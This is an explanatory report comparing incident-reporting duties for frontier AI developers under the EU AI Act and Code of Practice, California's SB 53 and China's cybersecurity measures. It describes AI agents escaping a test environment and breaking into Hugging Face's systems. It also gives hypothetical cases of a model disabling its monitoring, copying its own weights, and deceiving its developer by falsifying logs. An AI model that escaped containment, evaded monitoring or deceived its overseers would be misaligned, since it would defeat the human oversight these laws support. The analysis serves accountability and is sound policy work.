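# Serious incident reporting duties for frontier AI developers in the EU, California and China

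## Incidents, near misses and the three laws that require reports

An incident reporting duty requires a company to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong. Aviation and medicine have had such duties for decades. Three laws now impose them on developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and China's measures on cybersecurity incidents. Lawmakers wrote the European and Californian rules with those models in mind. The Chinese measures cover AI developers because they apply to anyone who runs a network in China.

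An event can be reportable under one of these laws but not another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped their test environment in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in injured no one. A California official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Under the AI Act, whether the incident is reportable depends on what harm followed and on whether the Act covers the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. If the servers had belonged to a network in China, the authorities there would have looked at the damage to the network and its wider effects,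 and it would have mattered little whether a person or a model caused it.

### Why governments want reports

A developer usually learns of a failure in its model before anyone else does, and outsiders may never learn of it. OpenAI and investigators it let in provided much of the public detail about the July break-in. Mission Local reported that those investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to study how well its safeguards had worked.

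The fullest official case for closing this gap is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. They argue that a regulator that collects reports of unwanted outcomes can find out about harms that nobody thought to list beforehand. Several reports read together may also expose a weakness that many companies' systems share, which the companies can then fix before it causes a costly accident. A standard channel also lets the government pass what it learns to the agencies and firms able to act on it. They expect the cost to be fairly low, because a company pays for a report only when something has happened, and the regulator can scale the paperwork to the severity of the event.

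California's legislators adopted much of this reasoning in the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces in full as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They added that reports should help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge in frontier models "that may pose a threat to the public". This purpose extends beyond harm already done, since a capability can be alarming before it hurts anyone. The legislators also found voluntary disclosure inadequate because some developers reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

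Both texts respond to a problem that the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may commit to rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma because the law generates evidence for later policy. On that view, an incident report is useful even when the authority that receives it can do nothing about the incident.

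Aviation is the usual precedent. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator. Bommasani and colleagues note that aviation reporting also offers limited immunity from enforcement, so that people will volunteer reports without fear of punishment. The parallel with AI is loose because aviation has enough flights and reporters for patterns to show up in the data. Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so a regulator may have to learn what it can from each event individually.

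A duty to report does not guarantee that incidents get reported, either. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Governments also have to read the reports, and they mention an estimate that running mandatory cyber-incident reporting to the US cybersecurity agency CISA will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits likely far exceed this. They advise starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and widening it with experience, because reporting systems with very broad criteria have sometimes buried important cases among trivial ones. Much of the argument over SB 53 since July 2026 concerns whether California began too narrowly.

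### The terms

In ordinary usage, an incident is any unwanted event that disrupts a system or does damage. Each of the three regimes requires reports of a narrower, legally defined kind of event, and the definitions differ. The EU's term is "serious incident", California's is "critical safety incident" and China's is "cybersecurity incident".

A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not. For example, a model might find a way to switch off the software that monitors it, and an engineer might notice within the hour and restore the monitoring. No harm results, but engineers may learn more from the event about the next accident than they would from a minor accident, which is why safety engineers in other fields collect near misses. Whether AI developers should have to report them is among the most disputed questions about these laws.

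A foundation model, which EU law calls a general-purpose AI model, is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these. Bommasani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among their examples from March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken all of them. Lawmakers in both California and the EU set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU presumes that a model is in its top class, models with "systemic risk", above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, although the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the EU threshold as under review. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year,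 starting by January 2027, on whether the state's definition still fits.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Someone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and remove the safeguards the developer put in it. A theft of weights may therefore cause no visible harm at first but considerable harm later.

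Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, whether or not anyone is harmed. The July break-in fits this definition because OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorized channels and reached the internet, which the company had meant to isolate them from. Loss of control ranges from an agent that ignores a stop instruction to a model that copies its own weights out of its developer's systems, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

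### The three regimes

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Commission's guidelines for providers, the Commission could not enforce it with fines until 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, sets out a detailed way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI as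 signatories, and xAI for the safety and security chapter alone. It does not list Meta or DeepSeek. Providers that have not signed must still report under Article 55 and show by other means that they comply.

Article 73 of the AI Act contains another reporting duty, which is easy to confuse with this one. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is for, not on how capable the underlying model is. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, issued that September, covers Article 73 but expressly excludes the duty on systemic-risk models, so a frontier developer cannot rely on it alone to determine its obligations.

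California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Its reporting duty applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a confidential portal that members of the public can also use (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will get an anonymized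 summary each year from 2027.

China's rules are the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued on 11 September 2025. They took effect on 1 November. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), they cover all network operators in China, domestic and foreign, once an incident reaches a set level of severity. The China Law Library's translation defines an operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. This includes banks, hospitals and online shops as well as AI companies, and there is no threshold for computing power. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces the basic duties to the earlier Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal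 Information Protection Law, to which the measures add a common scheme for grading and reporting incidents. Reports of the most serious incidents go to the cyberspace and public security authorities, according to Cybersecurity Help's *China mandates one-hour reporting for major cybersecurity incidents*.

Coverage is more complicated than these outlines suggest, especially for models that a company has built but not released. California's definition includes models whose training has only begun, and the Cal OES form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The EU rules are harder to interpret. The definition of a general-purpose model in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the European Commission's *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, calls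 for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. OpenAI attributes the July break-in mainly to an internal-only research model, so the two passages conflict in that case. In China, release does not matter in itself, because the duty applies to the network on which a model runs.

### Harm, event or network

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Code of Practice that spells out the Act's duties for systemic-risk models came out on 10 July 2025, the Chinese measures followed on 11 September, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. All three were written before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described most initiatives for managing AI risk as voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

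The three laws differ on whether the duty to report depends on the harm done, the kind of event, or the network affected.

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of a list of harms, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53 instead lists kinds of event, such as a loss of control or the theft of weights, but most of them count only if they cause injury or other harm, so the law is closer to the European approach than its structure suggests. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, which can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the Chinese measures, reporting depends first on damage to a network, an information system, or its data and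 applications, and then on the effect on the country, society or the economy. A developer would probably not have to report to the CAC that an agent had escaped its control and done nothing further, but it might well have to report an ordinary criminal attack that brought down its servers.

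## The EU duty to report serious incidents

The EU's duty comes from a single clause of the AI Act, Article 55(1)(c). The clause, as quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay, to the AI Office" relevant information about serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them". They must also inform national competent authorities "as appropriate". INNOQ's *Article 55*, an online edition of the Act, summarizes the article's three other duties as evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, and protecting the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

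### The clause phrase by phrase

To "keep track of" incidents, a provider has to gather information before it knows anything has gone wrong. According to act legal, the Commission reasons that the signs leading up to a serious incident are often scattered and short-lived, so a company may have overwritten them by the time it learns of the harm. In July 2026, after briefing the Commission privately, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. A Commission official then told Reuters that the incidents showed how much developers need to monitor their own systems, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

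To "document" an incident is to keep a record that the AI Office can examine later. The clause sets no period for keeping it.

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives them no fixed deadline, although Article 73 sets fixed deadlines for high-risk systems. A provider that has only the Act to go by must judge for itself how long it may investigate before reporting, and the Commission may later disagree.

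The report goes to the AI Office because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates this in its recitals. A national authority that receives a report therefore cannot enforce Article 55 against the provider, though it may need the information to protect, for example, a power grid on its territory. The clause does not explain when informing a national authority is "appropriate". Recital 115, in the European Commission's text, calls for reports to both the Commission and national authorities without that qualification. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

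The clause requires a provider to report "possible" corrective measures, which include those it has not yet taken, but does not require the provider to carry them out. Any obligation to do so would come from the separate duty to reduce systemic risks.

### Four harms

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in at least one of four outcomes. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists them:

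- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to report an incident only after it has led to one of the four harms in the definition of a serious incident. The Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include negative effects that are only "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider must also assess and reduce the risk of a disaster that has not occurred.

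Another problem with the definition is that it covers the malfunctioning of an AI *system*, while Article 55 places the duty on the provider of a *model*. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot with its interface, tools and filters. Often one company makes the model and another makes the system. A model provider could therefore rely on the literal wording to argue that it has no duty to report an incident in another company's product, or that a model on its own cannot have a serious incident at all.

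Neither argument looks strong. If the first were right, Article 55(1)(c) would miss most of the ways in which a widely used model does harm. The phrase "development or use" in Recital 115 suggests that the model's part in the harm is what matters, whoever built the product around it. The test in the Code of Practice is likewise whether the involvement of the provider's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. But the Code cannot change the Act's definition, because its glossary gives priority to the Act wherever Article 3 defines a term. The mismatch would probably matter most for models that a company tests internally and never releases.

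### How signatories must look for incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, "Serious incident reporting", turns the clause into a procedure. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website, reproduces the full text. Signatories promise to have processes for tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and to give those processes resources that match the severity of the incident and their model's degree of involvement.

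Measure 9.1 concerns the detection of incidents. Signatories will "consider" the Code's suggested methods for post-market monitoring, which runs from a model's release until its withdrawal. They will also review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers, incident databases and other outside sources, because a provider often cannot see the harm in its own logs. If a chatbot's advice contributes to a death, for example, journalists may learn of the death before the provider does. Signatories will also make it easier for users, companies that modify the model and companies that build products on it to report incidents to the provider or the authorities.

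The public has few ways to tell the AI Office that a provider has failed to report a serious incident. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office opened around the start of enforcement. The general complaints form excludes the obligations in Articles 53 to 55, so ordinary users cannot use it to complain about a hidden incident. Companies that build on a model can lodge such a complaint, and people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower inbox.

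### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items, which signatories supply to the best of their knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
2. the harm, and the victim or group that suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the material available that shows the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response
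7. what, if anything, the provider recommends that the authorities do
8. an analysis of the root cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed or that someone got around
9. patterns from post-market monitoring that may have a connection with the incident, such as data on near misses

The initial report needs only the first seven items. Signatories may leave out information that other EU law forbids them to disclose. If they do not yet know something, they say so in the report rather than delay it. The level of detail rises with the severity of the incident.

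Commitment 9 mentions near misses only in the ninth item. A near miss alone does not trigger a report, so the AI Office receives data on near misses only in connection with an incident that did cause harm.

The Code has a second route, however, that could oblige a developer to tell the AI Office about a near miss in which nobody was harmed. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report explaining to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a near miss involving the model or a similar one, has materially undermined that explanation. It must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. This route is slower, because the Code asks only that the update be complete in "a reasonable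 amount of time", and it depends more on the developer's judgment, because the developer decides whether its earlier reasoning still holds.

### Deadlines

Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the initial report depends on the type of event. It runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the provider must report even if it has only a reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm. Three of the deadlines have counterparts in Article 73, and these are identical.

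| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report under the Code | Limit for high-risk systems under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights | 5 days | None specific to breaches |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

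The time limits appear to be in calendar days, since the Code specifies business days elsewhere. They apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the measure does not define.

While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send the AI Office an intermediate report at least every four weeks. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A company that does nothing must therefore keep reporting, which gives it some incentive to fix the problem.

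Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that attackers used its model to break into a water company. Its initial report is due by 6 March, or by 3 March if it suspects that the attack also permanently disabled the pumps. If it reports the break-in on 6 March, it must send updates by 3 April, 1 May and 29 May. If it finishes its corrective measures on 10 June, the final report is due by 9 August. If attackers use the model in the same way against a second water company within the reporting period, the provider may add that incident to the first report, but the first incident's deadlines still apply.

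Signatories keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The Code requires them to keep technical documentation on a model for at least ten years after its release.

The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but such a breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). It may cause one of them, for example by exposing personal data in breach of EU law or by wrecking equipment, but the theft of a model's weights may cause none for months. If the Act's definition has priority, as the Code's glossary states, the five-day limit might only speed up reports on breaches that have led to a listed harm. On the other reading, every serious breach counts as a serious incident. The wording of Measure 9.3 favors this broader reading because it sets a deadline for the breach itself, regardless of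 its effects. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code support the narrower reading, since they state that the Code creates no new obligations and does not extend existing ones.

### Signatories and everyone else

Signing the Code changes how a provider shows that it complies with Article 55, but the duty is the same for all providers. The law firm act legal says signatories accept "a set of binding obligations", whereas the Commission maintains that the Code "does not impose obligations". The Commission is probably right in law, since the Code is voluntary and the duty comes from the Act. The distinction may matter less in practice, because the Commission undertakes in its *General FAQ* to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on the eighth day has missed a deadline that it publicly accepted, and would have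 to plead exceptional circumstances or argue that eight days were not an "undue delay" under the Act.

Companies that sign the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods, according to the European Commission. Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help keep their application of the Code consistent. A company loses the benefits for any chapter it opts out of. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains Commitment 9. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its preamble. Providers can rely on codes of practice only until the EU publishes a harmonized standard.

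The Code's fixed deadlines and its list of nine items do not apply to non-signatories such as Meta and DeepSeek, but the Code will probably influence how the Commission judges their own reporting processes. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply, so a non-signatory that took three weeks to report a death would have to explain why it needed longer than the Code's ten-day deadline.

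Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security.

The AI Office can check a provider's ability to detect incidents without waiting for one to happen. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The Commission has not named the recipients. One set of requests concerned safety and security, including how companies monitor models already on the market. A provider with weak monitoring may miss incidents it should report.

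### The template and later guidance

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a way to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that match the information in Commitment 9. The Commission said the form would promote consistent and transparent reporting and help providers meet the Code's commitments, according to the regulatory news service MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Common headings should also make it easier for the AI Office to spot a weakness that several companies share.

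The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with EU data protection law, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. That doubt is reasonable, because a useful root cause analysis may contain much the same facts as an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code requires signatories to describe any safeguard that failed. The firm also found that the form has no clear field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, even though the Code requires all three.

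The form does not settle what makes harm serious enough to report, and the Commission's more detailed work has concerned neighboring provisions. Its draft guidance on Article 73 interprets Article 3(49) at length. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left Article 55 unchanged but rewrote Article 56(6), which now requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish its assessment of the codes' adequacy. In October 2026, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The study is indirectly relevant to incidents because Commitment 8 requires companies to make someone responsible for managing the response to them. It recommends priorities and gives a detailed checklist for allocating such responsibilities.

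### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident but applies it to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on credit. They report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Freshfields describes several features of this regime that Commitment 9 lacks. Providers must also report within two days any "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Organizations that use a high-risk system must tell its provider when they find a serious incident, within 24 hours according to the Commission's draft guidance. A provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later investigation. Under Commitment 9, a signatory may retrain a misbehaving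 model immediately, provided that it documents what happened.

One event can fall under both articles. If a hospital's triage software runs on a systemic-risk model and wrongly sends home a patient who then dies, the software's provider may have to report under Article 73 and the model's provider under Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises that companies with both duties should align their reporting processes where they can.

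The July 2026 amendments bring the two channels closer together. Under the new Article 75(1a), a company that builds a high-risk system on its own model will generally send its Article 73 reports to the AI Office, which passes them on to the national authority. The amendments also postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk to December 2027 for most sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 probably has little to apply to until then, but Article 55 is already in force.

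### The case for a broad list, and its vagueness

According to Freshfields, the Commission says that incident reporting under Article 73 is meant to give authorities early warning, hold providers accountable, allow timely corrective measures and build public trust. Article 55 plausibly has the same aims, which help to explain why the Act defines serious incidents by the harm that results. A general-purpose model can contribute to an accident in a hospital, a bank or a chemical plant in ways that nobody could list in advance. A list of harmful outcomes covers these accidents however they arise, and a company does not first have to decide whether its model "malfunctioned" in a technical sense.

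Graded deadlines make such a broad list workable. They are better understood as reflecting how quickly harm can grow while the authorities remain unaware than how grave it is, since a hacked network must be reported sooner than a death. The Code associates systemic risks with speed, a tendency to set off further failures, and difficulty of reversal, among other features. Attacks on networks and infrastructure often have all three, and a government that hears of one within days may still be able to warn other targets. A death is irreversible, but a report on the tenth day may be as useful for preventing the next one as a report on the second.

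The threshold for a serious incident is vague. Three of the four categories of harm use the word "serious" without specifying how severe the harm must be, and the infrastructure category also requires a disruption to be "irreversible", so a day-long blackout might not count. The fundamental rights category is too broad because it omits the word "serious". Read literally, it covers any breach of EU data protection or anti-discrimination law in which a model played a part. A model with hundreds of millions of users may contribute to many small breaches, and reporting all of them would overwhelm the AI Office.

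The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is the best available guide to what these terms mean. As Freshfields summarizes it, serious harm to health includes a hospital stay or a serious psychological condition. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption is irreversible if nobody can reliably restore the service without long delays, for example because a substation must be rebuilt or patient records are gone. If it is still unclear after two days whether a disruption is irreversible, the provider should file an initial report. For fundamental rights, the draft limits reporting to serious violations that affect many people, a limit that the Act's text does not contain.

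This guidance expressly leaves out Article 55, but it interprets a definition that Article 55 shares. It would be odd for the same words to mean something different in a model provider's report, so a systemic-risk provider would be sensible to start from the guidance. The Code also makes it easier to report when in doubt, because signatories can report on suspicion, submit incomplete reports and correct them later. Together, the guidance and the Code deal fairly well with the risk that companies will not know whether a borderline injury or blackout counts.

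The rules work less well for incidents whose harm is hard to fit into any of the four categories. An engineer may be able to undo an intruder's damage to a server by wiping and restoring the machine, and it is doubtful that such damage counts as serious harm to property under the draft's test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Companies can easily report under these rules if they want to, but a company that prefers not to can still argue that no listed harm occurred. In the first days after an incident, that company may be the only party with the evidence to test its claim.

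## California's duty to report critical safety incidents

Where the EU starts from harms, California's SB 53 starts from four kinds of event. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), calls them critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
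3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

An event that fits none of these categories does not have to be reported, even if someone dies. For example, if a chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death, the provider may have to report it to the AI Office under the EU rules, but probably does not have to report it in California if the model stayed under control and nobody tampered with its weights.

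### Catastrophic risk

Both the catastrophe category and the deception category depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

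- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something equally unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information a model provides if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from harm that a model caused together with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to that harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not damage to property, so a hack that wiped $2 billion off a firm's market value would not qualify because of that loss alone.

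The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explains why the list takes this form. Governor Newsom's expert working group had advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. Each item on the list used to require an expert. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one.

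The oversight condition leaves out many attacks. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and do $2 billion in damage, the attack had human supervision, so it probably falls outside the definition unless the model also evaded someone's control. The word "foreseeable" might exclude more, since a developer could argue that a particular disaster was unforeseeable. A court would probably resist that argument, because the act is meant to be read broadly to serve its purposes.

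### What each category covers

The weights category covers outsiders who steal weights, employees who copy them without permission, and anyone who alters them, for example so that the model no longer refuses to help with weapons. It could also cover a model that copies its own weights to outside computers. The developer must report only once someone has died or suffered bodily injury as a result. If thieves take a model's weights in March and use the model to poison someone in November, the developer has nothing to report before November. To report it then, the developer must connect the poisoning to its stolen model, which may be difficult because the thieves run their copy on computers it cannot monitor.

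The state would rarely first learn of a disaster from a report in the catastrophe category, though the report might reveal that a model was involved. The category's wording leaves some doubt about how large the harm must be. The natural reading is that the harm itself must exceed the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. On a looser reading, an event that could have killed hundreds but killed three would also count, because the risk has materialized. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a hearing on 16 July 2025, supports the stricter reading by describing the threshold as capturing only "the most dire situations".

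SB 53 does not define loss of control. The loss-of-control category requires bodily injury, but one injured person is enough and the injury need not be serious. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed another company's databases, the event would not be reportable here unless the damage passed $1 billion, which would bring it into the catastrophe category.

Only the deception category requires no harm, but it has several other conditions. The model must deceive its own developer, not just a user or another company, and must do so to defeat controls or monitoring. Developers do not have to report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this exception does not cover other tests. If a model falsifies its activity logs during a test of its programming skill, for example, the exception does not apply because the test was not designed to elicit deception.

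The remaining condition, that the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to apply. A developer must decide whether its model's behavior makes a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase or what evidence would show it. Two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same logs, and a company that decides not to report does not have to tell anyone it considered the question.

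### Deadlines and contents

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be a police force or a public safety agency, depending on the incident, and need not be Cal OES. The Assembly committee's September analysis explains that such bodies can respond faster than Cal OES, and in ways that Cal OES may not be able to. According to the analysis, the developer must still report to Cal OES within 15 days after raising the alarm. The statute is slightly less clear, because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one.

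The 24-hour rule would miss some imminent dangers. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and three of the four categories of incident require harm to have occurred. If a developer learned that a terrorist group had stolen its weights and planned an attack for the next day, the rule would not apply, because the theft would not be a critical safety incident until someone was injured. The Assembly committee gave the example of a developer that detects its model helped to develop a bioweapon. Under the enacted wording, that discovery would not clearly trigger the alert either until the weapon had harmed someone. A company in that position would very likely call the police anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to.

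The report itself can be very short. The Cal OES form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

SB 53 does not require a root cause analysis, an account of the victims, or a list of corrective measures, all of which the EU's Code of Practice asks of its signatories. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the trade group TechNet objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. But a company can complete such a short report without all the facts and correct it later.

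The act imposes no general duty to look for incidents, unlike the EU's duty to "keep track of" them. Large frontier developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they break the law if they do not follow those frameworks. A frontier developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue does not need a framework, so it must report incidents it discovers but has no stated duty to monitor for them. The act does not define discovery, although the definition matters a good deal for both groups.

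### Who sees a report

Cal OES runs the reporting portal under its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. It must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to use the portal for models below the 10^26 threshold.

Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The state constitution required the Legislature to justify exempting the reports from public records requests. The Legislature found that the reports may contain information that could endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident.

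From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary that anonymizes and aggregates the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters pointed out before the law took effect that readers will not learn which models were involved. Anonymity may still be difficult to preserve. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* counted only five companies that the law would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If there is one incident in a year, almost any useful detail could identify the company, and Cal OES may have to leave that detail out.

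The state could also learn of an unreported incident from a company's employees. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the reporting law and tells the Attorney General or a federal authority. The same protection applies to warnings of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are not covered, so an outside tester who saw an incident would lack this protection.

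This part of the law has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It includes the theft of any foundation model's weights if the theft leads to injury or property damage. The wider definition affects which employees are protected, since protection depends on their responsibilities, but it doesn't change what a company must report.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal use* of frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give to Cal OES in writing.

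According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, the most serious risks may appear well before a company releases a model, when its public reports on released models would not mention them. These summaries could therefore give the state its best view of near misses. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use, and an honest assessment of that risk would presumably consider a recent case in which one did. But the state gets only the company's summary of its own assessment, and the statute does not require that summary to describe particular events.

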